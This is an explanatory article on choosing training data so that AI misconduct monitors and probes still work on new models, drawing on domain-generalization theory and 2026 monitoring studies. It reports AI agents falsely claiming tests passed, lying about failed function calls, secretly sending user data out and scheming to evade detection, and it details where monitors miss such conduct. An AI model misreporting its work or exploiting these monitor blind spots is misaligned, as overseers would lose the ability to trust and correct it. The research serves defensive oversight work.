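# Choosing training data so that AI behavior monitors work on models they have never seen

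## What a monitor is and what it must transfer to

A behavior monitor is a classifier that reads a record of what an AI model did and scores it for misconduct. When the score passes a threshold the operator has set, the system blocks the response or sends the transcript to a human reviewer. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) distinguishes monitors that look for users trying to cause harm from monitors that look for dangerous actions by the AI itself.

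Developers train many monitors on transcripts labeled as bad or harmless. The transcripts come from existing models, but the monitor will run on whatever comes next, which might be a new release, an old model with new instructions, or a copy that a customer has fine-tuned on its own data. Whether the monitor still works depends a good deal on which transcripts the developers chose.

### What each kind of monitor reads

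The quickest monitor to set up is a prompted language model. The operator gives a general-purpose model a description of the misconduct and the transcript, then asks for a verdict. Martin and Roger ask the model for a single character, 1 for bad and 0 for harmless. Their score is the model's probability for 1 divided by the sum of its probabilities for 1 and 0. This method needs no training data, though the operator still needs labeled transcripts to test the monitor.

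A language model prompted to
 judge conversations may not make a good monitor. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, collected customer-service conversations in which an AI agent claimed to have done something, such as issuing a refund, that the database did not show. Five language models were tested under five styles of prompt, and no combination distinguished these conversations from real successes with an AUROC above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models treated a confident closing message as evidence of completion, but false claims of success contain such messages too. A much simpler program, a logistic regression on word and word-pair counts, reached 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data. Advani had labeled these conversations partly by the wording of the closing message, which favors a program that counts words, but the gap was wider (0.95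 against 0.54) on a second benchmark whose labels did not depend on wording.

The language models in that test are now old. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with only a simple prompt, to find unfaithful claims in agents' reports, and it found 60% of them. They also built a detector on the same model using a taxonomy of the ways such reports go wrong, and it found 87%. So the case for training a monitor depends on test results, and it may weaken as models improve.

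A fine-tuned classifier reads the same text as a prompted one, but it is a language model trained on labeled transcripts to output the label directly. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained theirs on about 85,000 conversations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used roughly 70,000 prompts for classifiers that detect requests for help with biological weapons. Such a classifier learns what to respond to from its examples, including accidental patterns in them. Martin and Roger trained a model to recognize harmful requests and then changed its prompt to ask whether the user was French. The model still answered yes when given the kinds of harmful request it had seen in training.

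A probe does not read text at all. As a language model processes a transcript, it turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into long lists of numbers, its activations, and a probe is a small classifier that takes those lists as input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out several designs. The simplest has one learned weight vector $w$. It takes the dot product of $w$ with the activation $x_j$ of each of the $n$ tokens and averages the results:

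$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

A learned constant and a sigmoid function then turn the average into a number between 0 and 1. Google runs probes on Gemini, its main language model, partly because Gemini has already computed the activations, so the probes add almost no computation.

The two text-based kinds accept a transcript from any model. A probe is built on one model's activations and can't be applied directly to another's. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) explains why. Models differ in depth and in how many numbers they use per token (2,048 in one of the models tested, 4,096 in two others). Even when the sizes match, the hundredth number in one model has no particular relation to the hundredth in another. The paper's method is to run the same few hundred "anchor" examples through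 both models and describe each new transcript by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors. A probe trained on the angles in one model then runs on the other without new labels. On average it kept at least 85% of its AUROC above chance, but the losses were uneven. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, AUROC fell from 89 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

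Operators also combine different kinds of monitors. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues describe, a probe scores everything, and a prompted model gives the verdict only when the probe's score falls between two thresholds. Two monitors of the same kind can also differ a lot in what the builder tells them to judge. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested prompted monitors on prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions for the agent in an email or web page. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUROC of 0.99, while those that judged the content of the conversation got 0.52, close to guessing.

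### What makes a policy new

A policy, in the machine learning sense, is whatever produces the behavior being monitored, which here means a model together with its fine-tuning, instructions and sampling settings. Changing any of these creates a new policy for the monitor to work on.

The obvious change a monitor must handle is a switch to another developer's model family. Advani found that agents that had failed a task reported success 13% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found a similar spread when coding agents faced a user who insisted on something that the project's own documentation contradicted. Over six replies each, OpenAI's Codex went along every time without mentioning the contradiction, and Anthropic's Claude Code never did.

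Moving a monitor to a later version or another size of the same model is a smaller change than moving it to a different model, but the outputs can still differ. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a classifier that predicted which of four sizes of Qwen2.5, a model series from Alibaba, had written a text. It was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Instructions can change a model's behavior without changing its weights. In *Truthgate* (2026), a small Qwen model worked on programming tasks whose tests could not all pass. One version of the prompt forbade editing the tests and told the model to say so if they could not all pass. The model reported the failure in all 12 runs. When the prompt omitted the instruction to report, and half the runs had higher stakes, the model declared the task done in 4 of 12 runs, though it disclosed the problem each time.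 Twelve runs per version on one small model are too few to estimate rates reliably, but they show that a small edit to the prompt can change behavior.

Sampling settings have a subtler effect. A higher temperature, for example, makes a model pick less likely tokens more often, so the same weights produce more unusual transcripts. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, and therefore the activations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that probes often lost accuracy after fine-tuning but rarely after quantization, which stores the same weights at lower precision.

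### When the inputs change and when the rule changes

All of these cause distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. A classifier learns to estimate $P(y \mid x)$, the probability that a transcript $x$ has the label $y$, where $y$ is either bad or harmless.

In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces the notion to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. Suppose a new coding model writes reports that are twice as long and full of headings. A report that contradicts the command log is still false. A monitor that learned to compare reports with logs may make more mistakes on this unfamiliar text, but what it learned is still correct.

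In concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes because a cue no longer means what it did. Feng and colleagues built a clear example. In their training data, every call an assistant made to an external function succeeded, and the conversation was labeled "safe". In one of their test sets, the assistant pretends that a missing function exists or says that a failed call succeeded. At a threshold that flagged 1% of safe conversations, their fine-tuned classifier caught 91% of the familiar kinds of misconduct but 0.6% of these deceptions.

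If $x$ is the whole transcript, including the command log, then a lie about a function call counts as a lie whichever model tells it, so the true rule $P(y \mid x)$ has arguably not changed. The rule that changed is $P(y \mid \phi(x))$, where $\phi(x)$ is the part of $x$ that the classifier was using. This rule can change completely even when $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. That helps builders, who cannot control the next model but have some control, through the training data, over which $\phi$ the classifier learns.

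*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that simply moving all the data in one direction can produce concept shift. For example, if a new model sounds more confident in every report, honest or false, a level of confidence that used to suggest a false report is now little evidence either way.

The share of bad transcripts can also change while bad and harmless transcripts each look the same as before. This is called label shift, or prior probability shift. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes how to correct for it with Bayes' theorem if the new share is known. The paper calls concept shift hard to adapt to because the relation between input and label has changed in an unknown way. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, data alone cannot show whether label shift or covariate shift has occurred.

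### Counting errors when misconduct is rare

Two numbers describe a monitor at a given threshold. Recall is the share of bad transcripts it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless transcripts it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses "miss rate" for one minus recall and "false alarm rate" for the FPR.

AUROC summarizes the ranking over all thresholds at once. It is the probability that a random bad transcript scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

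$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

where $S^+$ is the score of a bad example and $S^-$ that of a harmless one.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 transcripts a day, of which 100 are bad. A monitor with 80% recall and a 1% FPR flags 80 of the bad transcripts and about 10,000 of the others, so reviewers would open about 126 flagged transcripts for each bad one they found. If the FPR were 0.02% and recall stayed at 80%, there would be about 200 false flags a day, and two in seven flags would be correct. For a given monitor, recall would probably fall, because the stricter threshold also loses true flags.

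For this reason a single good-looking AUROC settles little. Gao trained a probe to predict whether an agent would obey a prompt injection, and over individual attempts it had an AUROC of 0.92. Gao then grouped the attempts into cases of ten and set a threshold meant to give false alarms in at most 5% of cases. The probe caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Part of the trouble is the grouping: if each harmless attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the attempts are independent, then ten of them have a $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%, chance of at least one. A threshold for the whole case has to be far stricter. (Gao had required at least 40 unsafe cases for a firm result, so the zero is best read as a warning.)

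Cunningham and colleagues, and later Martin and Roger, use a variant of AUROC that puts the FPR on a logarithmic scale and covers only 0.1% to 10%. This is closer to what an operator needs, although the 0.02% in the calculation above is still below that range. Feng and colleagues report recall at a fixed FPR of 1%.

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how common misconduct is in the sample. So does the F1 score, which combines precision with recall. Benchmark results for either are therefore a poor guide to performance on live traffic, and Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 because of this dependence. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector for unfaithful reports that had a precision of 91% on a sample where about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful, and it wrongly flagged 2.2% of the faithful claims. If its error rates stayed the same but only one claim in 10,000 were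 unfaithful, about 0.4% of its flags would be correct.

### AI-written text as a testbed

Much of the evidence on how classifiers transfer between models comes from a related problem, telling AI-written text from human writing. That problem is convenient to study because a researcher who asks a model for 10,000 essays knows that a machine wrote every one, and can have 10,000 more from a different model the same day. Labels for misconduct are slower to get and less certain. Yang, He and colleagues started with 395 disputed claims by coding agents and had to leave 56 unclassified because they could not tell from the records what state the work had been in.

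But detecting AI text and monitoring for misconduct require a classifier to learn different things. Each generator (the model that wrote a given text) has a recognizable style, and the classifier in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* could still identify the generator after the researchers had shuffled the words at random. A detector of AI text needs to find that style, but the style is irrelevant to misconduct and can mislead a monitor. If one model wrote most of the bad examples, a classifier can do well in training by recognizing that model, and this shortcut fails when the models change.

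False positives also behave differently for AI-text detectors and misconduct monitors. A new model doesn't change human writing, so a text detector keeps roughly the false positive rate that its builders measured on people's essays, but its recall drops. A misconduct monitor's harmless transcripts also come from the new model, so both of its error rates can change at once. A text-detection result that looks reassuring about false positives may therefore not carry over to misconduct monitors.

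### A team with a month to prepare

Suppose a team has 20,000 labeled transcripts of coding agents at work and wants to catch agents that falsely report passing tests. A new model will arrive next month. Real agents do make false reports. In one session that Yang, He and colleagues examined, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line with the number of files checked, 236, then reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error.

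How often this happens depends a lot on the definition. Of 435 work reports that Yang, He and colleagues sampled, 37% contained at least one unfaithful claim, counting every kind of overstatement. In their separate collection of 339 claims that agents had taken back after a user's challenge, only 6% were misreported results of checks. In *Low-Cost Assays*, most of the agents never, in 12 runs, took a shortcut and reported the job as done. The team's bad transcripts may therefore be much more common than the 100 in a million above, or they may be uncommon. The team should define a false report before it counts them.

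The label must also reflect both what the agent did and what it said. In one set of runs in *Truthgate*, a label based only on the agent's actions marked nine runs as false claims of success, even though in all nine the agent had reported that it edited the contradictory test.

The team has no transcripts from the new model, so it does not know how the model words its reports, how often it misstates test results, or whether the phrases that indicate dishonesty in today's agents will also indicate it in the new model.

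## What theory says about unseen sources of data

Monitoring a model without having any transcripts from it is a case of what theorists call domain generalization. A domain is one source of data with its own distribution, such as one policy working on one kind of task. The learner uses labeled examples from some domains in a family to choose a classifier, then has to apply it to another domain in that family. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, distinguish this from domain adaptation, where the learner also has unlabeled examples from the new domain. A monitoring team's problem becomes domain adaptation once the new model starts producing traffic.

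Most of the theory concerns the plain error rate. For a classifier $h$ and a domain $D$ it is

$$\text{err}_D(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x) \neq y]$$

The error rate is an awkward measure for monitors, because if 100 transcripts in a million are bad, a monitor that flags nothing has an error rate of only 0.01%. The results below make more sense for samples with equal numbers of bad and harmless transcripts, where the error rate is the average of the miss rate and the FPR. Even then, an error rate of 1% is compatible with any FPR from 0 to 2%, and an operator may need an FPR of 0.02%. A team can therefore use the theory to help decide which data to collect, but not to set the monitor's threshold.

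Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) point out in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* that no classifier's performance is guaranteed if there are no limits on how the new domain may differ from the training domains. In their small example, the label depends on ten yes-or-no features and a hidden factor. An eleventh feature reveals the hidden factor almost perfectly in the two training domains but is random in the new one. A classifier that used all eleven features had error rates of 1% and 4% in the training domains and 49% in the new one. Another, which ignored the eleventh feature, was wrong 20% of the time in all three domains, so choosing by training error would have favored the classifier that did worse in the new domain.

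### Bounding the error on a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bounded the error on a target domain $T$ of a classifier trained on a source domain $S$:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of classifiers that training could produce, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error on the source, which a team can measure on held-out transcripts from its current models.

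The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest value of $\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T$ that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can reach. Suppose a monitor reads only an agent's closing message, and the new model words its false reports exactly like its honest ones. No such monitor can do well on the new model, so $\lambda$ is large however much data the team collects. Letting the monitor also read the command log could lower $\lambda$.

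The divergence in the middle measures how differently two classifiers can disagree on the two domains:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = \sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}} \left|\Pr_S[h \neq h'] - \Pr_T[h \neq h']\right|$$

One candidate monitor might flag reports that contradict the command log, while another flags confident wording. They disagree on only 2% of the old model's transcripts, because its confident reports were mostly the false ones. The new model sounds confident in every report, and the monitors disagree on 30% of its transcripts. Half the divergence is at least the difference between these rates, 0.28. With a source error of 4% and a $\lambda$ of 2%, the upper bound on the error for the new model is at least 34%.

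To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that attains $\lambda$. The error rate of $h$ on the target is at most the error rate of $h^*$ there plus the rate at which the two disagree. This disagreement rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

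A team can't compute this bound for a model that doesn't exist yet. Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell unlabeled samples of the two domains apart (the better it does, the larger the divergence). This requires transcripts from the new model, and estimating $\lambda$ also requires labels for those transcripts. Before release, the team knows only the first term, the monitor's error on the training data.

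Having the transcripts doesn't make the number useful either. Estimating the divergence from $m'$ unlabeled examples per domain adds a further term to the bound:

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the bound fails and $d$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. A linear probe on 4,096 activations has a VC dimension of 4,097. With 20,000 transcripts from each model and $\delta = 0.05$, the term is about 8.3, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. Bringing it down to 0.05 would take more than a billion transcripts per model.

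The bound can also be very pessimistic even with unlimited data, because it allows for the worst pair of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, including ones no team would deploy. *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a single score separates two classes perfectly at zero in both domains, but one class makes up 10% of the source and 90% of the target. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains every threshold on the score, half the divergence is 0.8, so the bound allows an 80% error rate for a classifier that makes no errors. Zhang and colleagues compare only classifiers that are nearly optimal on the source, which removes most of this pessimism, but their measure still requires labeled data from the target.

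The bound can still guide training in the weeks after a new model's release, once some of its behavior has been labeled. Ben-David and colleagues consider a learner that gives weight $\alpha$ to the error on labeled target examples (here, from the new model) and $1-\alpha$ to the error on source examples (from the old models). Sampling noise aside, this weighted error differs from the true target error by at most $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda)$. So the more the new model differs from the old ones, the more weight a few hundred new labels should get, up to the point where the noise in such a small sample outweighs the gain.

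### Training for the worst domain

With several training domains, a builder has to decide how to combine their errors. Plain training minimizes the average loss over all the examples, and the literature calls it empirical risk minimization (ERM). Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss on whichever group is doing worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the objective as

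$$\min_\theta \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

where $\theta$ is the classifier's parameters, $\ell$ is its loss on an example and $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$.

An upper bound on the worst group's error rate also holds for every mixture of the groups. Suppose a monitor has an error rate of 4% on transcripts from model A and 10% on those from model B. If 30% of the traffic comes from A and 70% from B, the overall rate is $0.3 \times 4\% + 0.7 \times 10\% = 8.2\%$. No mix of the two can exceed 10%, so lowering the worst group's error rate lowers the maximum for any mix.

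With models A and B as the groups, group DRO protects an operator whose customers move from A to B. The operator should worry much more about a new release, because group DRO guarantees nothing for a third model that writes reports neither A nor B would write. The monitor's error on that model could be 2% or 60%.

*Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, a survey by Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), presents an extension that covers domains outside the mixtures. This bound, by Albuquerque and colleagues, assumes covariate shift, in which the labeling rule stays the same. It includes the distance from the new domain to the nearest mixture and the largest distance between any two mixtures. Adding a training domain can shrink the first distance but never the second, which may grow. The bound therefore doesn't settle whether a more varied training set helps, though it suggests choosing additions likely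 to resemble future models over ones that are merely unusual.

The groups don't have to be models, and Sagawa and colleagues defined them in a more useful way. One of their tasks was to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, negation words like "never" and "nobody" were a strong sign of contradiction, so Sagawa and colleagues made six groups, one for each combination of label and presence or absence of a negation word. The smallest group, sentences that did follow despite containing a negation word, had 1,521 of the 206,175 examples.

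A monitoring team could do the same with confident and hedged reports, each split into true and false. If a new model differs from the old ones mainly in how often its confident reports are false, its transcripts are close to a mixture of these groups, even though they are far from any mixture of the old models' transcripts. This works only for shortcuts the team has thought of.

Group DRO also fails easily in practice. When Sagawa and colleagues trained their sentence classifier to convergence, accuracy on the worst group was 65.7% with plain training and 66.4% with group DRO. Large networks can fit every training example, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves group DRO almost nothing to improve. When training was stopped early, worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with plain training and 77.7% with group DRO, though group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 points lower.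 On an image task with only 56 training examples in its smallest group, a group DRO model trained with a strong penalty on large weights still did 15.4 points worse on new images from that group than on the training images, compared with a gap of 1.0 point for the largest group. A monitor's worst-group error on a few dozen training transcripts is similarly poor evidence about that group, let alone about a mixture containing it.

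### Looking for a rule that holds in every domain

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is an attempt to find the lasting rule directly. As Wang and colleagues set it out, the method splits the classifier into a part $g$ that extracts features from the input and a part $f$ that turns the features into a verdict. It then solves

$$\min_{g,f} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \varepsilon^i(f \circ g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f \in \arg\min_{f'} \varepsilon^i(f' \circ g) \;\text{ for every } i$$

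where $\varepsilon^i$ is the error on training domain $i$. The constraint requires one $f$ to be the best possible verdict rule for every domain at once, given the features.

Suppose 80% of model A's confident reports are false, but only 30% of model B's are. If confidence is the only feature, the best $f$ for A flags confident reports and the best $f$ for B does not. No single $f$ is best for both, so $g$ has to drop the feature. A contradiction between the report and the command log means a false report in both models, so $g$ can keep that feature. The exact problem is hard to solve because its constraint contains an optimization for every domain. The practical version adds a penalty that grows as the shared $f$ moves away from each domain's best $f$.

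The method's best-known critics are Rosenfeld and colleagues, who analyzed in 2020 when it fails. In the linear case, it can fail when the training data comes from too few models for the number of shortcuts available. Suppose honest reports from models A and B look alike. A's false reports are 2 units longer than the honest ones and 1 unit more confident, while B's are 1 unit longer and 2 units more confident. Each cue differs in strength between the two models, but the sum of the cues is 3 in both. With everything else equal, a monitor that adds length to confidence has the same best rule for A and for B, so it satisfies the method's constraint while relying entirely on shortcuts. Adding a third model whose false reports are 1 unit longer and 1 unit more confident would rule out this monitor, because the sum there is 2, and no other weighting of the two cues gives the same total in all three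 models.

In general, a linear version of IRM needs more training domains than there are shortcut features. Any word or phrase in a text could be a shortcut, so a team with transcripts from five or ten models won't have enough domains to rule them all out.

Whether a feature's connection with the label will last matters more than whether the feature is a cause or an effect of the label. This also contradicts the intuition behind the method, that the ideal features are the label's causes. In the example by Jalaldoust and colleagues, the classifier with a steady 20% error used only the label's direct causes. A third classifier used a consequence of the label, and its error was between 3% and 5% in all three domains.

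Related methods are designed to make the domains indistinguishable. *Representation via Representations* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2020) trains an encoder against an adversary that guesses which domain each encoded example came from. Its guarantee for unseen domains covers only those close to the training domains. The approach is also risky when misconduct is more common in some models than in others. Among Advani's agents, it ranged from 13% to 89% of failed tasks. If the encoding had the same distribution for the agents at both extremes, a monitor that used only the encoding would flag both equally often. Its error rates on the two agents would then total at least 76 percentage points, an average of at least 38%.

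### Plain training is hard to beat

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested whether methods like these were any better than ordinary training. Their test suite, DomainBed, had seven image datasets, each with several domains (one dataset has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object). They compared nine methods, including ERM, group DRO, IRM and several that align features across domains. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

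When carefully tuned, empirical risk minimization (ERM) matched the best of the other methods. It also beat the best earlier published results by 0.8 to 2 points on the four standard datasets used for that comparison. The
comparison with published results somewhat favors ERM, which ran on a larger network than most of the earlier work used.

Part of the explanation is how researchers chose settings such as the learning rate. In some earlier papers, they did not report how they chose them, so they may have tuned on the test domain. A team preparing for an unreleased model has no test domain to tune on. It can tune on held-out examples from all its training domains, which assumes that the new domain resembles them. Or it can leave out one training domain at a time and pick the settings that do best on the omitted domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing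 its settings is incomplete.

I think the reader needs to understand how the groupings differ to see that the result fits with the large gains Sagawa and colleagues found for group DRO.

In six of DomainBed's seven datasets, changing the domain alters how the images look but probably not their correct labels, and the methods used the domains as groups. Sagawa and colleagues knew the misleading cue in advance and built their groups around it. Special training methods probably help a team more if it knows which misleading cues its monitor could learn than if it knows only which models its data came from.

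Researchers have since reported methods that do better. Zhang and colleagues found that with many existing methods, including ERM, a small change to a trained classifier's parameters could sharply reduce accuracy on the new domain while accuracy on the training domains stayed high. They proposed a method that trains against such changes and reported consistent gains on four image datasets. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023) uses DomainBed's protocol to test a method that makes the distribution of losses similar across the training domains. It beat methods based on causal reasoning, though it did worse on one dataset. These gains were all on images and were reported by the methods' inventors. For a text monitor, well-tuned ERM is still the sensible place to start, and any special method should have to beat it on a model family that neither has seen.

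### How many domains are enough

The guarantee for mixtures does not cover new domains, but a stronger guarantee does if the training domains are a random sample from the family. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume that some distribution $\mathcal{P}$ generates the domains, and that at least one classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ does reasonably well on all of them. They seek a classifier whose error stays below a threshold $\tau$ on nearly every domain that $\mathcal{P}$ could produce.

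The number of domains needed depends on the domain shattering dimension. $\mathcal{H}$ shatters a set of domains, at threshold $\tau$ and margin $\alpha$, if for every way of splitting the set into two parts, some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ has an error below $\tau - \alpha$ on each domain in the first part and above $\tau$ on each domain in the second. The dimension is the size of the largest set that $\mathcal{H}$ shatters.

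With $\tau = 10\%$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, models A and B form a shattered set if training could produce four monitors: one with an error below 5% on both models, one with an error above 10% on both, one below 5% on A and above 10% on B, and one with the reverse. In that case, a good result on A doesn't guarantee a good result on B. If every monitor that does well on A also does well on B, the pair can't be shattered, and data from one of them provides much of what a monitor needs for both.

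Let $d_G$ be this dimension and $n$ the number of training domains. Dwork and colleagues choose the classifier whose worst error over the training domains is smallest, which is the group DRO objective with each domain as a group. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of domains on which its error exceeds $\tau$ is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{d_G \log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

They also prove a nearly matching lower bound, for a slightly stricter threshold and a slightly larger family of domains. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the share of future domains on which the monitor fails takes about twice as many training domains.

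Pooling all the data and minimizing the average error (ERM) does not give this guarantee. Dwork and colleagues imagine one classifier with a 30% error on every domain, and another with no errors on half the domains and a 50% error on the rest. ERM selects the second because its average error is lower, at 25%, but on half of all new domains it does no better than guessing. This doesn't contradict DomainBed, which measured average accuracy. If an operator would rather have a monitor that is mediocre on every model than one that is excellent on some and fails on others, they have a reason to look at the error on the worst domain as well as the average.

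The dimension is at most proportional to $d \log(1/\alpha)$, where $d$ is the ordinary VC dimension. So any class of classifiers that can be learned from a finite sample in one domain can also be learned from a finite number of domains. But for the linear probe above, this upper bound is in the thousands, and no team has thousands of independent policies to train on. The actual dimension can be far smaller, and it is 1 when all the domains are similar enough. Dwork and colleagues note that it is generally difficult to compute, so a team can't use the theorem to set a target number of models.

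### More domains or more examples

Collecting transcripts from more models reduces a source of uncertainty that collecting more transcripts from the same models does not. Suppose a monitor's error rate averages about 10% across models, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and a team wants to estimate that average from 20,000 transcripts. If the transcripts come from 4 randomly chosen models, the choice of models contributes an uncertainty of $8/\sqrt{4} = 4$ points, while the limited number of transcripts contributes only about 0.2. Spreading the same 20,000 transcripts over 16 models cuts the first figure to 2 points and leaves the second about the same. Adding a million transcripts from the original 4 models would leave the first figure at 4 points.

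A bound by Blanchard and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, has the same structure. One of its terms shrinks with the square root of the number of domains, whatever the number of examples in each, and another shrinks as each domain gets more examples. Pooling everything into one large domain generally makes the bound worse. (The classifier in that theorem also receives a description of the domain it is working on, which a monitor normally doesn't.)

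Each domain still needs enough examples to estimate a classifier's error rate there. In the theorem of Dwork and colleagues, the number required per domain is proportional to $(d + \log(n/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is how far off each error estimate may be. This number rises very slowly as the team adds domains. Collecting ten transcripts from each of 2,000 policies would be a poor way to use this method, because ten transcripts are too few to distinguish a 4% error rate from a 10% one.

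Two papers from September 2026 make stronger claims about small samples, but their proofs have errors. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, argues that the number of examples needed per domain falls in inverse proportion to the number of domains, down to a fixed minimum. The proof assumes that one classifier fitted to all the domains together has a training error at least as low as separate classifiers fitted to each. In fact, its error is at least as high. If two domains contain the same inputs with opposite labels, separate classifiers can be perfect, but any single classifier is wrong half the time on average, however many examples there are. A minimum number per domain is plausible, but the formula is not a sound basis for deciding how many examples to collect.

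In a companion paper, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026), Zheng argues that stronger regularization, meaning a heavier penalty on complicated classifiers, tightens the guarantee when data is scarce. The paper's rates don't hold either, because they depend on a standard inequality with the wrong scaling. Sagawa and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for regularization. Zheng also acknowledges that no training method can control the part of the error caused by differences between old and new domains.

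### Is the next model a random draw?

The guarantee from Dwork and colleagues and the usual interpretation of leave-one-out results both depend on the new domain being drawn independently of the training domains and from the same distribution. Successive model releases are neither independent of each other nor drawn from the same distribution.

AI models are not independent sources of data, because developers build new models from earlier ones, reuse training data and sometimes train one model on another's output. Suppose a team collects transcripts from ten versions in one family, and the monitor's errors on any two of them have a correlation of 0.8. For estimating the average error, the ten versions provide as much information as $10/(1 + 9 \times 0.8)$, or about 1.2, independent models.

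AI models also don't come from a fixed distribution. Developers change their models on purpose, and many of the changes go in a consistent direction, such as toward longer tasks or fewer of the mistakes that customers complained about. Even a large and varied random sample of last year's models can contain nothing like next year's. Testing on one held-out model at a time partly hides this drift, because most held-out models have both older and newer relatives in the training set. A team can look for drift by training the monitor only on models released before some date and testing it on later ones, then comparing the result with a random split that has the same number of training models. If the monitor does clearly worse on the later models, treating models as random draws from a fixed distribution is too optimistic for the team's data.

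The assumption is much safer for some other kinds of new policy. A company that hosts 500 customers' fine-tuned models can pick 40 at random, and the next customer's model will probably resemble the population those 40 came from. A team can also draw system prompts, temperatures and tasks at random from the range it expects in use. The assumption then holds by design, as long as the range is right. But the team cannot control what another developer will release next month.

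## Which kinds of misbehavior and tasks to include

The team with 20,000 coding transcripts wants to catch agents that falsely report passing tests. Next month's model may do something else, such as deleting a failing test or copying a customer's files to an outside server. The team can't afford labeled examples of every kind of misconduct, and it can't collect examples of kinds that nobody has thought of. So it needs to know whether a monitor trained on many kinds of misconduct also catches other kinds.

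In several experiments from 2026, varied training data helped on average, but much of the benefit came from examples that resembled the misconduct left out of training. For some kinds of misconduct, adding other kinds to the training set made almost no difference.

### Misconduct that the training data lacks

Commercial safety classifiers are trained on so many kinds of harm that an outside researcher can hardly find one that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own classifiers on a deliberately narrow dataset. They took prompts from a public collection of chat conversations, had a language model answer them with varying degrees of harmful intent, and used another model to label the responses as safe or unsafe. They then tested the classifiers on seven kinds of misconduct excluded from training. They named the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

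Two of the seven kinds involve calls to external functions. In one, which the classifier almost never caught, the assistant lies about missing or failed functions. In the other, it makes extra calls without mentioning them, such as emailing the user's data to a third party. The test sets for the other five kinds contain jailbreaks (disguised requests that get a harmful answer), code with security holes, scheming (reasoning in which the assistant plans harm and tries to avoid detection), extreme flattery, and attempts to control what the user does.

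The classifier that caught 91% of familiar misconduct was built on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. At the same threshold, its recall averaged 31% over the benchmark's seven unseen kinds of misconduct, ranging from 83% for controlling behavior to almost zero for the 1,998 examples of insecure code. Including the familiar misconduct raises the average to 39%.

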